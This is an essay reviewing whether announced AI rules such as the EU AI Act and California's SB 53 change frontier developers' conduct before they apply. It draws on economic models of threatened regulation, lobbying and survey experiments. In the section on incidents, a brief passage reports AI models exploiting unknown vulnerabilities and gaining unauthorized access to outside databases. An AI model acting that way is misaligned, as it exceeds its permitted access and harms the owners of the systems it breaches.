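# Whether announced future regulation changes AI developer behavior before it binds

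## Coming rules for AI developers and what counts as an early response

Governments usually announce a rule well before companies have to obey it. A legislature debates and passes a bill whose duties begin at a later date, and sometimes regulators can't investigate or fine companies until later still. Two laws that apply to developers of the most capable AI models have followed this sequence. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, came into force in August 2024. Its duties for makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Gemini, began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce them only from August 2026. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and its duties began in January 2026.

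Before an announced law takes effect, a company may start early on what the law will require or try to change it, and a large company has the staff to do both at once. How companies respond matters for how governments should write such laws. A long delay does the public little harm if the announcement alone improves safety practice. But if companies mostly use the delay to weaken the rule, the notice that lawmakers give out of fairness helps companies undermine the law.

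The companies in question are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a broad-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework (a "frontier AI framework" in the statute) that sets out how the company tests its models for severe risks and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The nearest equivalent in Europe is the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that providers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act.

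### The threat behind voluntary action

Companies often act on a public problem before any law requires them to, and political scientists have long suspected that the prospect of a law is part of the reason. They call this prospect the shadow of hierarchy, meaning the possibility that government will legislate if private actors do not solve a problem themselves. The idea goes back to Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist who studied how public and private bodies bargain when a government could impose a decision on them. Héritier and Lehmkuhl's *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* applied it to European regulation, using "hierarchy" to mean the decisions of legislatures and executives. The shadow can include inducements as well as threats, but the relevant part here is legislators' threat to pass an adverse law unless the companies concerned change their behavior.

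On their account, such a threat can induce companies to regulate themselves effectively and give them a reason to keep doing so to avoid a law. Acting voluntarily so that a rule is dropped, delayed or weakened is called forestalling the rule. A regulator may be quite content with that outcome if the voluntary measures are good, but it has been cheated if they are not.

Héritier and Lehmkuhl add that a company's response depends on how likely it thinks the law is and what form it expects the law to take. A threat is therefore credible when firms think the law is likely to pass, to apply to them and to be enforced. Divided government makes a threat less credible, and Héritier and Lehmkuhl cite a case, from Héritier and Eckert's work on the paper and plastics industries, in which two departments of the Commission disagreed about whether to legislate.

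At various times, it has been doubtful whether AI rules would pass, apply or be enforced. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the stricter forerunner of SB 53. The law firm ZwillGen lists the SB 1047 requirements that SB 53 left out, including safety procedures before training, annual third-party audits and the capacity to shut a model down completely. Any developer that prepared for those duties in the summer of 2024 would have been preparing for a law that never took effect. Federal preemption, in which a US federal law or order displaces state laws on the same subject, also made it uncertain whether a state law would apply. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues note in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that an attempt in Congress to impose a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws failed a few months before SB 53 became law. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI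 Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which judged that the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for the EU's AI rules, would have too little staff and budget to enforce them.

Anticipatory compliance is when a company does what a coming rule will require before the rule legally applies. In *Recital 178* of the AI Act, European legislators encourage providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit, to begin complying voluntarily during the transition. The European Commission also set up the AI Pact for this purpose, and its *AI Act* page says the pact invites companies to meet the key obligations. In the months before SB 53 applied, Kumayama and colleagues advised clients to check whether they crossed the thresholds, then start drafting the framework, set up a procedure for reporting incidents, and revise employment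 contracts and non-disclosure agreements to fit the new whistleblower protections. Most of this is legal and administrative work, and a company could do nearly all of it without changing how it tests its models.

### The stages of a rule

This section distinguishes four points in a rule's timeline. At the proposal stage, a text exists but may not become law. Adoption makes it law. Its duties legally begin on the application date, and an authority can investigate or punish breaches from the enforcement date.

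SB 53 passed through the early stages quickly. The legislative tracker FastDemocracy, in *Artificial intelligence models*, dates its introduction to 7 January 2025 and its passage through the state Senate to 28 May. But it was only on 9 July, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that its sponsor announced the amendments that turned it into a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September and Newsom signed it on the 29th. The statute sets no starting date of its own for these duties, so California's usual date applied, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* explains is 1 January of the following year. Developers therefore had about three months between signature and duty, and less than six from the day the duties appeared in the bill. (They had known since SB 1047 that California wanted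 something of the kind, which is why it is hard to say on what day this rule was "announced".)

The European timetable was longer, and the rules for general-purpose models applied a year before the Commission could enforce them. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* dates adoption to spring 2024 and entry into force to 1 August of that year. The chapter on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, except for the article on fines for their providers, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines only from 2 August 2026.

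| | EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Spring 2024; in force 1 August 2024 | Signed 29 September 2025 |
| Application date | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Enforcement date | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| Extra time for models already on the market | Until 2 August 2027 | None |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover | $1 million per violation |

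During the year between the second and third rows of the European column, the law applied but carried no penalty. A developer that met its duties in the autumn of 2025 was therefore not complying early in the strict sense. The European Commission reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that during this time its AI Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and reduce risks. California had no such interval, because its Attorney General could sue from the first day the law applied.

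Announced dates also change. In 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act to delay some duties, citing late technical standards as one reason. The main duties for one group of high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for the rest moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The dates for general-purpose models did not change, though Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* records that member states and EU institutions discussed postponing those duties too before they applied. Guidance can arrive late even when the date holds. In *Recital 179* of the Act, legislators called for codes of practice to be ready by 2 May 2025 so that providers could show compliance on time. The Commission published its Code on 10 July (Kroet 2025, *EU waiting for companies to sign delayed AI Code*), which left developers about three weeks to follow the final text before the duties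 began.

### What a company can do with the time

Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to comply early. Compliance takes time, rushing it costs more, and a company that already does what the law demands can tell customers and the regulator so. Acting early to forestall a law looks much the same from outside, at least at first. A developer that publishes a safety framework while a bill is pending may be preparing to comply with the bill or to argue that legislators need not pass it. The two differ in the company's purpose, which outsiders cannot see, and in whether the company maintains the framework after the bill fails.

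Lobbying over the content of a rule is easier to trace. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million. Another California Legislature analysis lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Critics call such episodes regulatory capture, meaning regulation made or applied to serve the regulated industry rather than the public. The term does not fit every case, because a company that points out a real defect in a draft is also lobbying, and a narrower law may be a better one. Concessions also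 do not always last. In 2026 California adopted standards for independent third-party audits of AI, as CBS News reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

Early compliance can also follow lobbying. A company that has helped remove the expensive parts of a bill can comply early with the rest at little cost, and then present this as evidence of good faith.

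Some companies may try to avoid or delay compliance with a coming rule. The transitional provisions of the AI Act, which EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, gave providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. A model released on 1 August 2025 had two more years to comply than one released the next day, so developers had a reason to hurry releases. A developer can also keep a model off the European market or move an activity to a place where the rule does not apply.

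The prospect of a rule that makes safety promises enforceable can, in principle, lead developers to weaken those promises before the rule takes effect. SB 53 created such an incentive. From January 2026, a large developer could be fined for breaking its own safety framework, and it had to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to it. Neither rule applied in December 2025, so a developer with ambitious promises on its website had a reason to weaken them before the new year, while it could still do so without having to publish a justification.

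A company can also wait. Waiting helped makers of high-risk systems in Europe, who gained twelve or sixteen months when the dates moved, while those who had already spent money on compliance had done so sooner than necessary. For makers of general-purpose models, waiting would have been a bad choice, and how bad depends on the penalty. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a single violation in California, compared with 3% in Europe.

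### Changed practice and changed paper

Early action of any kind may be substantive, meaning the firm changes what it does, or symbolic, meaning it changes only what it publishes or promises.

SB 53 could prompt either a substantive or a symbolic change. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Suppose a developer that has always tested its models in-house reads this provision in the autumn of 2025 and brings in an outside laboratory to check whether its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. That change is substantive because it adds a new test, and the result might delay a release. If the developer instead only adds a sentence to its usual documentation saying that no outside evaluators took part, the change is symbolic, though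 it seems to satisfy the plain words of the statute equally well. The developer wouldn't even need to write a new document, since a system card, the technical report that many developers already issue with a model, counts as the required report if it contains the right information.

Symbolic change has some value because once a promise is public, employees, journalists and rivals can hold the company to it, and under SB 53 so can the Attorney General. But it is far easier to observe than a change in practice. Anyone can download a framework and note its date, whereas finding out whether a company tests its models more carefully than it did a year ago usually takes access that outsiders lack. A study that counts documents will therefore tend to overstate the response to a coming rule.

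### What developers would have done anyway

Suppose a developer publishes its first safety framework in October 2025, a month after Newsom signed the law. To know whether the law caused this, one would have to observe the counterfactual, which is the same company in a world where California had passed nothing. That is impossible, so researchers studying early responses always have to look for a substitute.

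The California Legislature declared in the findings of SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as an industry best practice. It legislated because not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The existence of a framework at a leading company is therefore no evidence that SB 53 changed its behavior before taking effect. The resemblance between what developers do and what the law requires is also weak evidence, since legislators wrote the existing practice into the law. But the earlier frameworks do not show what developers do without the prospect of regulation, either. Some date from years when lawmakers in Brussels and Sacramento were already working on rules, and the prospect of those rules may have helped to produce the frameworks.

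Other pressures push developers in the same direction as the coming rules. A bank that buys an AI system wants assurance that the system will not cause a scandal, and investors fear lawsuits. When one developer publishes a framework, its rivals look careless without one. Many people who build these models also worry about what the models could do, and would want them tested under any government.

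Incidents may also prompt developers to tighten their safeguards. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, observes that in the year after SB 53 passed, AI models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that some of the most prominent cases fell outside the new law. A developer that tightened its safeguards in the autumn of 2026 did so soon after those hacks, but also just after becoming liable to European fines, so either could have prompted the change.

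The usual remedy is to compare firms that face a rule with similar firms that do not. This is hard to do in frontier AI because there are few developers, and they sell to much the same world market, so most face both the European and Californian rules. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier laws, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The best comparison group might be companies with revenues between $100 million and $500 million, which an earlier draft of SB 53 would have treated as large developers but the final text did not. But there cannot be many of them at the frontier, and they differ from the larger developers in money and staff as well as in legal duties.

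The most successful threats of regulation may never become law. When companies act well enough, or persuasively enough, to forestall a rule, researchers have no application date to study. Research that starts from enacted laws therefore leans toward cases in which voluntary action failed to satisfy legislators.

Economists have formally modeled how a rational firm would respond to a threatened rule under stated assumptions, but these models do not show whether real firms respond that way. Experiments come closest to isolating the effect of a threat because they vary it deliberately, but their settings are artificial. Case studies follow industries that promised to regulate themselves, and research on environmental and financial regulation measures what firms did between the announcement of a rule and its application. The evidence on AI developers is more recent and less controlled. It consists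 of audits of their published safety commitments, dated records of what they did around the European and Californian deadlines, their own and their employees' accounts of why they acted, and records of lobbying and campaign spending.

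## Formal models of firms facing a threatened rule

*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) notes that companies around the world have signed hundreds of voluntary environmental agreements since the early 1990s, many of them in Europe. Economists built most models of threatened regulation to explain why companies sign these agreements. In the models, a firm can take a costly measure that benefits the public, and it wants to spend as little as possible. The measure is usually pollution control, but the same mathematics would apply to safety testing an AI model, provided that outsiders could see how much testing the firm did.

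### The expected-cost condition

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997; journal version *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, 1998) models one regulator and one firm bargaining over how much pollution the firm will remove voluntarily. If they agree, the firm does what it promised and no law follows. If the talks fail, a legislature imposes a law with some probability.

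The firm therefore weighs a certain cost against an uncertain one. Write V for the cost of the voluntary measure, R for the cost of the threatened rule and p for the probability that the legislature imposes it. A firm that cares only about its average cost accepts the measure if

V ≤ p × R

The right-hand side is the expected cost of the rule, which is the average cost to the firm if the same situation arose many times. If a rule would cost 100 and has a probability of 0.6, the expected cost is 60, so the firm will offer at most 60.

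Now suppose the firm can spend 15 on lobbying that cuts the probability to 0.3. Refusing to agree would then cost it an expected 30 from the rule plus 15 for lobbying, so its largest offer falls to 45. The firm doesn't have to lobby to get this discount, because a regulator who knows it could lobby will settle for less. (If the firm has already spent the 15, it can't recover that money by agreeing, so its largest offer falls to 30.) Records of lobbying spending can therefore understate how much a firm's ability to lobby has weakened an agreement.

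The condition gives the most protection that a firm will accept. The regulator also has a minimum, because it can break off the talks and hope the law passes. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) expresses both limits as inequalities. For example, suppose q units of protection cost the firm q² and bring the public benefits worth 20q. Welfare, the public's benefit minus the firm's cost, is highest at 10 units, where the benefit is 200 and the cost is 100. If a law requiring 10 units has a 0.6 probability of passing, its expected cost and expected welfare are both 60. The firm will then accept up to about 7.7 units, which cost it 60, and the regulator will accept as few as about 3.7, which give a welfare of 60.

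The regulator and the firm settle between 3.7 and 7.7 units, depending on who holds the bargaining power. If the regulator holds it, welfare rises from 60 to about 95. If the firm holds it, the public gets 3.7 units, worth about 74, instead of the 6 units, worth 120, that the law would have brought on average. Welfare still stays at 60, because the firm saves exactly what the public loses.

Segerson and Miceli show that a mutually beneficial agreement always exists in the one-firm case. Fleckinger and Glachant find the same in their own model, because an agreement provides a moderate level of protection with certainty, which both sides prefer to a gamble between a strict law and nothing, and because it saves the regulator the cost of getting a law passed. Segerson and Miceli also find that a higher probability of legislation generally raises the level of protection, and that a high enough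 probability can, but need not, produce the best level. This is possible because firms can choose their own methods under a voluntary measure, which often makes it cheaper for them than a law with the same effect. If this flexibility cut the cost of the full 10 units from 100 to 80, the firm would accept all 10 once the probability of legislation reached 0.8.

These results overstate the case for voluntary agreements because the model assumes that the regulator wants what is best for society and the firm keeps its word. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant 2003), a contest between lobbies determines the probability that the law passes. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant 2004) combines lobbying by the polluter with an agreement that the regulator cannot fully enforce. The agreement then never achieves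 the best level of protection, but it comes closer than legislation, which the polluter's lobbying also distorts. Lyon (2000) is more skeptical in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. A government may offer a voluntary program because political opposition has made an effective tax impossible, and the program is then a weak substitute for the tax.

### A rule that early action cannot stop

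Once a legislature has passed a rule, a single company can rarely get it repealed by behaving well. After Newsom signed SB 53, no voluntary framework could have stopped the law's requirements from taking effect in January. A firm in this position compares the cost of complying now with the cost of complying later.

Suppose compliance costs 100, paid once, and the rule applies in a year. The firm uses a discount rate of 10%, so a payment of 110 next year weighs the same as 100 today, and it sees a 20% chance that legislators will repeal the rule before it applies. The expected cost of waiting is

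0.8 × 100 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 73

Suppose a firm can comply now for 100 or wait a year, with a 20% chance that the rule is repealed first and a 10% annual discount rate. If complying later costs the same, the expected cost of waiting is 0.8 × 100 ÷ 1.1, or about 73, so the firm waits even though it thinks the rule will probably apply and intends to obey it. If late adoption costs 40% more, because the firm has to hire in a hurry or rebuild a finished product, the expected cost of waiting rises to 0.8 × 140 ÷ 1.1, or about 102, and the firm acts early. It would wait again if the chance of repeal were 22%. With a 20% chance of repeal, early action saves money only if late adoption costs over 37.5% more.

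An expected postponement, like a possible repeal, weakens the incentive to prepare early, so a firm that foresaw the delay to Europe's rules on high-risk AI systems had less reason to start. The incentive also depends on whether a cost is one-time or recurring. A firm that builds a testing laboratory a year early only brings forward a payment it would have made anyway, but one that starts paying for outside tests on every model a year early adds a year of bills and saves nothing later. On this reasoning, a developer should publish documents early because they cost little at any date, invest early where rushing later would be expensive, and leave recurring work until the rules apply.

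Early compliance gives the public an extra year of protection, and welfare rises if that year is worth more than the cost of spending the money earlier. Welfare can fall if legislators repeal the rule because it was a bad one, since the firms that complied early have then paid for something of little value.

### Volunteering enough to keep a law away

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, considered a threat from consumers, who must organise before they can get a law. Because organising is expensive, a firm can keep consumers out of politics by voluntarily doing enough that the remaining gains from a law would not justify a campaign. Maxwell and colleagues compare this with a company deterring a rival from entering its market, except that the firm deters consumers by making them better off, while a company usually deters a rival by making it worse off.

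*Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004), by two of the same economists, presents a simple version that also shows how the firm's choice changes with the probability of a law. An industry first chooses how much protection to provide voluntarily, and cannot undo that choice. A "green group" then decides whether to pay for a campaign. If it does, the regulator proposes the best level of protection, and the proposal passes with probability p.

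Using the numbers above, suppose the campaign costs 20. If the industry has already volunteered v units, a law would add 10 − v units, each worth 20 to the group, so the group gains 20 × p × (10 − v) on average from campaigning. It stays out of politics if this gain is no more than 20, which happens when v is at least 10 − 1/p. The industry will volunteer either exactly 10 − 1/p units or none, because any smaller positive amount costs money without stopping the campaign.

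| Probability that the bill passes | Units needed to keep the group out | Cost of volunteering them | Expected cost of doing nothing | Industry's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.3 | 11 | 15 | Volunteers |
| 60% | 8.3 | 69 | 60 | Waits |
| 90% | 8.9 | 79 | 90 | Volunteers |

When the bill has little chance of passing, a small voluntary step by the industry is enough to deter the group from campaigning. Below 10%, the group would not campaign even if the industry did nothing. When the bill is almost sure to pass, the industry expects to bear nearly the full cost anyway, so it volunteers slightly less than the bill would require, and the group accepts because it saves the cost of a campaign. In between, the group demands a lot and the industry still has a fair chance of avoiding the rule, so the industry risks the bill passing instead of volunteering enough to prevent a campaign. Lyon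 and Maxwell conclude that a more probable rule may produce either more voluntary action or less. This goes against a common view among economists, reported in Segerson's (2018) literature review, that voluntary approaches work best under a strong regulatory threat.

Uncertainty about the opponent can also increase voluntary action. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the industry does not know whether an opposing group's campaign costs are low, medium or high. It can do enough to satisfy a group with medium costs and risk facing a more active group with low costs, or it can do enough to satisfy any group. The second option is better for the industry when the possible costs are close together, when a bill would probably pass, and when no single cost is much more likely than the others. Lyon and Maxwell offer this as an explanation for why some American companies cut greenhouse gas emissions under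 George W. Bush, whose administration rejected mandatory limits.

Both sides gain whenever the industry in the table volunteers. At 15%, the industry pays 11 instead of an expected 15, and the group gets protection worth about 67 instead of paying 20 for a campaign with an expected value of 30. The group can hardly lose, since it could always have campaigned instead. But the public is protected only as well as the group represents it. If a campaign costs 100 and the probability is 0.6, the industry can prevent the campaign by volunteering 1.7 units, even though the campaign would have won 6 units on average. If the activists pay for their own campaigns while everyone enjoys the results, the activists gain by saving the 100, but everyone else is worse off.

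Fleckinger and Glachant return to a regulator who negotiates, and they let the regulator's effort determine the probability of a law. The firm moves first and takes some amount of voluntary action, r. The regulator then tries to negotiate an agreement and, if that fails, decides how hard to push for legislation. It raises the probability of a law until the extra effort would outweigh the benefit, which depends on how much higher welfare would be under the law than at r. The more the firm has already done, the smaller this difference is and the less the regulator pushes.

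Suppose a 0.6 probability of a law costs the regulator 30 in effort, and this cost grows with the square of the probability. If a firm does 4 units voluntarily, at a cost of 16, the welfare at stake falls from 100 to 36 and the probability falls to about 0.22. The firm's expected cost falls from 60 to 34. If the regulator can act only through a law, the public also benefits, because welfare net of the regulator's effort rises from 30 to about 68. But if the regulator can negotiate an agreement and holds the bargaining power, the firm's voluntary action lowers the most it will accept from 7.7 units to 5.8, and welfare falls from 95 to about 83.

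Fleckinger and Glachant find that self-regulation improves welfare where only legislation can follow and reduces it where a negotiated agreement follows. The firm self-regulates only when doing so lowers its final cost. But the result depends on the order of events. In an earlier model by Lyon and Maxwell, the government tries to legislate first and offers a subsidized agreement only if legislation fails, and self-regulation does not reduce welfare.

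### Early commitment and weaker standards

The models so far fix the content of the threatened rule and vary only its probability. In practice, regulators often write the details after firms have started to respond. *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 1998) models a market with one high-quality and one low-quality seller, in which the government sets a minimum standard.

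The sellers profit from offering different levels of quality. Buyers who care about quality go to one and buyers who care about price go to the other, so neither has to cut prices much. A minimum standard forces the low-quality seller to improve. The high-quality seller improves too, but the quality gap narrows and they compete harder on price. Buyers get better products at lower prices and buy more of them. Total welfare rises, but the industry's profits fall.

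Lutz and colleagues show that if the high-quality seller can commit to a quality level before the regulator issues the standard, the regulator sets a weaker standard, and welfare is lower than if the regulator had moved first. The regulator chooses a weaker standard partly because that seller's quality is already fixed, so a strict standard can improve only the other seller's product. Welfare is lower even if the high-quality seller is well above the minimum and earns public praise for it.

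In the published version, *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*, Lutz and colleagues warn against long delays after a legislative mandate, because the delay gives the leader time to commit. The AI Act had such a delay between its adoption and the Code of Practice that filled in its duties. But the argument holds only if the leader cannot easily reverse its choice. A factory meets this condition better than a published policy does, because a regulator who expects a developer to rewrite its policy has no reason to treat it as fixed.

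The effect of self-regulation on welfare also depends on what the regulator can influence. In a variant of their model, Fleckinger and Glachant fixed the probability of legislation and let the regulator influence the strictness of the proposal. Self-regulation then made no difference to welfare.

### Activists and the wait for a regulator

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a company that faces both a government that can legislate and activists who can organize a boycott. "Private politics" refers to the pressure that activists put on a firm directly.

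When no regulator is active, private politics (direct activist pressure on firms, such as boycotts) helps activists and harms firms, which regulate themselves to avoid or end a boycott. When a regulator is active, firms regulate themselves to forestall a public rule, and private politics benefits them at the activists' expense. A group that campaigns for voluntary commitments while a bill is pending may therefore help companies avoid a stricter rule.

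Egorov and Harstad find that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. A regulator who thinks the firm may soon regulate itself has a reason to wait, and the firm has a reason to wait while the regulator does. Public welfare rises if the administrative savings are worth more than the harm that continues during the delay. That may be true for slow, reversible harms but may not be for severe accidents, because a single event during the delay could outweigh years of administrative savings.

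### Free-riding when the whole industry is under threat

A government often threatens a whole industry rather than a single firm. Each firm then wants the others to make the effort that keeps the rule away, which economists call free-riding. Segerson and Miceli found that free-riding can make a voluntary agreement less likely, and Dawson and Segerson worked out who takes part when an agreement does form.

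In one example, two identical firms each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 to 16 and will tax both firms $4 per unit unless they reach the target voluntarily. Under the tax, each firm would emit 8 units and earn $96 before tax and $64 after it. If both volunteer, they also emit 8 units each but pay no tax. If only one volunteers, it must cut its emissions to 6 units to meet the target alone.

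| Profits (firm 1, firm 2) | Firm 2 volunteers | Firm 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 volunteers | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| Firm 1 does not | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

If firm 2 volunteers, firm 1 does better by staying out, earning $100 instead of $96. If firm 2 stays out, firm 1 does better by volunteering, earning $84 instead of $64. So exactly one firm volunteers. It does all the work, the other earns more, and the industry still meets the target. Dawson and Segerson show that the same pattern holds for larger numbers of firms, with some taking part and the rest benefiting.

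The industry prefers this outcome, which leaves it $184, to the tax, which would leave it $128. Society is worse off than under the tax. Tax payments only move money from firms to the government, so the $184 should be compared with profits before tax, which would have been $192. The voluntary route wastes $8 because one firm makes deep, expensive cuts while the other makes none. Society still gets the full reduction in pollution, so if the tax was never really available, it may be better off than if nothing had been done.

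Dawson and Segerson assume that the tax is certain to follow if the firms miss the target. If the tax instead has probability p, their numbers imply that a firm earns $100 − 36p on average when neither firm volunteers. A firm acting alone will accept $84 only if p is at least 0.44. A trade association that could commit both firms to share the work would accept $96 each once p reached 0.11. Between these two values, the industry would gain from volunteering, but no firm volunteers. A collective threat therefore has to be much more credible than an individual one, unless the firms can bind each other.

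Trade associations do not always prevent free-riding. Dawson and Segerson quote a 1997 European Environment Agency survey that found a high degree of free-riding by small and medium-sized companies when associations took part directly. For negotiations with several firms, Manzini and Mariotti (2002), in *A bargaining model of voluntary environmental agreements*, derived a "toughest firm principle", under which the outcome depends essentially on the firm with the most aggressive attitude toward environmental control. If the same logic applies to AI, one reluctant developer could set the terms for all the others.

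### Predictions and omissions

The models make testable predictions. Most imply that firms do more as a rule becomes more probable, and Maxwell and colleagues found support for this in data on releases of toxic chemicals. In Lyon and Maxwell's version, firms' efforts can dip at intermediate levels of threat, so a study that fits a straight line through all levels could miss a real response. Once the threat has passed, firms that acted to forestall a rule should relax whatever measures they can reverse, while firms that were preparing for a rule they could not stop should mostly keep what they have built. Under a collective threat, the models predict that only some firms will volunteer. Egorov and Harstad also predict more activism and self-regulation in the United States and more public regulation in Europe, which they regard as consistent with the facts.

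The probability of a rule is the hardest of these quantities to measure, because the relevant probability is the one firms believed at the time, and that can't be inferred from inaction alone. An AI developer may have taken few voluntary measures in 2024 because it thought SB 1047 was unlikely to pass, or because it thought the bill was likely to pass and not worth trying to stop.

Most of the models leave out reasons a firm might welcome a rule. Fleckinger and Glachant count only what a firm does beyond the actions that are already profitable in the market. This isolates the political motive in theory, but is seldom possible with real data. Lyon and Maxwell acknowledge that firms do not always want to prevent regulation, and that a firm may act early to raise its rivals' costs. A large AI developer that already runs expensive tests might prefer a law that requires every developer to run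 them. Models built on threats also ignore the rewards governments can offer. Innes and Sam (2008) describe Performance Track, an American program that let participating companies report less often and gave them more flexible air permits.

Enforcement also gets little attention. Lyon and Maxwell assume that the government enforces any law perfectly and at no cost. Exceptions include Glachant's work on weakly enforced agreements and Volden and Wiseman's *Governmental Regulation and Self-Regulation* (2012). In Volden and Wiseman's model, a firm can ignore, meet or exceed a quality standard that the government cannot effectively enforce, with the risk of a political or interest-group reaction afterwards. That setting more closely resembles the year when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied without fines.

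Most of these models assume that everyone can observe how much protection a firm chooses to provide, and that the regulator or the activists then decide whether it is enough. For AI, the most serious omission is the possibility that outsiders can judge a company only by what it announces. In that case, the cheapest way for the company to satisfy the expected-cost condition is to publish a document, which lowers the probability of a law just as real protection would. The welfare results no longer hold, because they all count protection that the public actually receives.

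## Experiments on managers, polluters and voters

The formal models assume that managers weigh a threatened rule and act on the result, and that voluntary action makes voters, activists and officials less eager for a law. Researchers can test both assumptions by randomly choosing which participants face a threatened rule or hear about a company's pledge. With enough participants, the two groups otherwise have only small chance differences, so a clear difference in behavior must come from the threat or the pledge. The comparison group shows what people would have done anyway, but the participants in these experiments do not run AI companies.

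### Managers who read about AI regulation

Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, surveyed more than a thousand managers in the United States. They randomly gave some of them one of four texts about regulation, which Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the researchers' own summary, describes:

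- a possible general law like the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill to make large firms assess their own AI systems;
- rules from the agency that oversees the manager's industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration for healthcare;
- a reminder that existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights already covers AI;
- data privacy law like the California Consumer Privacy Act.

The managers then rated how important five issues were to them and said in how many business processes, from none to ten or more, they would adopt AI in the following year. The average answer was about 3.4 processes. All four texts raised concern about safety and lowered the number of processes in which managers said they would adopt AI. Concern about privacy, bias and transparency also rose, though not significantly for every text. None of the texts made managers more concerned about layoffs.

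Managers also divided a hypothetical AI budget among six categories. On average they gave 22% to research and development, 19% to hiring, 16% to training, 15% each to strategy and to buying AI software, and 13% to computing and data. The texts on a general law, agency rules and existing law each raised the share for strategy by two to three percentage points, mostly at the expense of training and software. Managers also planned to hire more managers, but not more technical workers.

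That is a sizable shift for a category that averaged 15%. But "strategy" in this survey meant fitting AI to the company's business plan, which could include safety work or consist mostly of meetings. The plan to hire managers rather than technicians suggests more planning and paperwork, but gives little indication of whether testing would change.

Managers reacted to the reminder about existing law much as they did to the proposed law, even though the reminder threatened nothing new. Part of the effect may therefore come from thinking about law at all, or from guessing what answer the researchers wanted, rather than from expecting future rules. The privacy text is closer to a test of a rule that exists but does not yet apply, because *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) had reported results by September 2019, and the California privacy law took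 effect in January 2020. Managers who read that text also planned to adopt less AI, but the Brookings summary does not list it among the texts that raised spending on strategy.

The responses varied with the firm and the rule. The trade-off between greater concern and lower adoption was stronger in smaller firms, which have less money and staff to spare. It appeared in healthcare and retail but not in automotive and transport, where the researchers suggest managers may have expected a friendly regulator that was removing obstacles to AI. The working paper, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, also found that rules from a specific agency reduced adoption less than general regulation did. As Héritier and Lehmkuhl argued, managers seem to respond to what they expect a rule to contain as well as to whether they expect one.

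These managers worked at firms that used AI or might start to, and nobody later checked their stated intentions against what they did. They answered about three years before the release of ChatGPT and before the European Commission had proposed the AI Act. They also differ from developers in a way that affects the main result. A hospital worried about AI rules can buy less AI and keep treating patients, whereas the equivalent for a frontier developer would be to delay or cancel a model, the product it depends on.

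### Polluters who can avoid a tax together

Economists have also recreated the threat of regulation in the laboratory, with real money at stake. Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2006), in *An Experimental Exploration of Voluntary Mechanisms to Reduce Nonpoint Source Water Pollution*, had people at Cornell University play polluting firms in groups of six. The game models farm runoff, where a regulator can measure the pollution in a river but not each farm's contribution. Suter, Segerson and colleagues (2010) published a journal version, *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution*.

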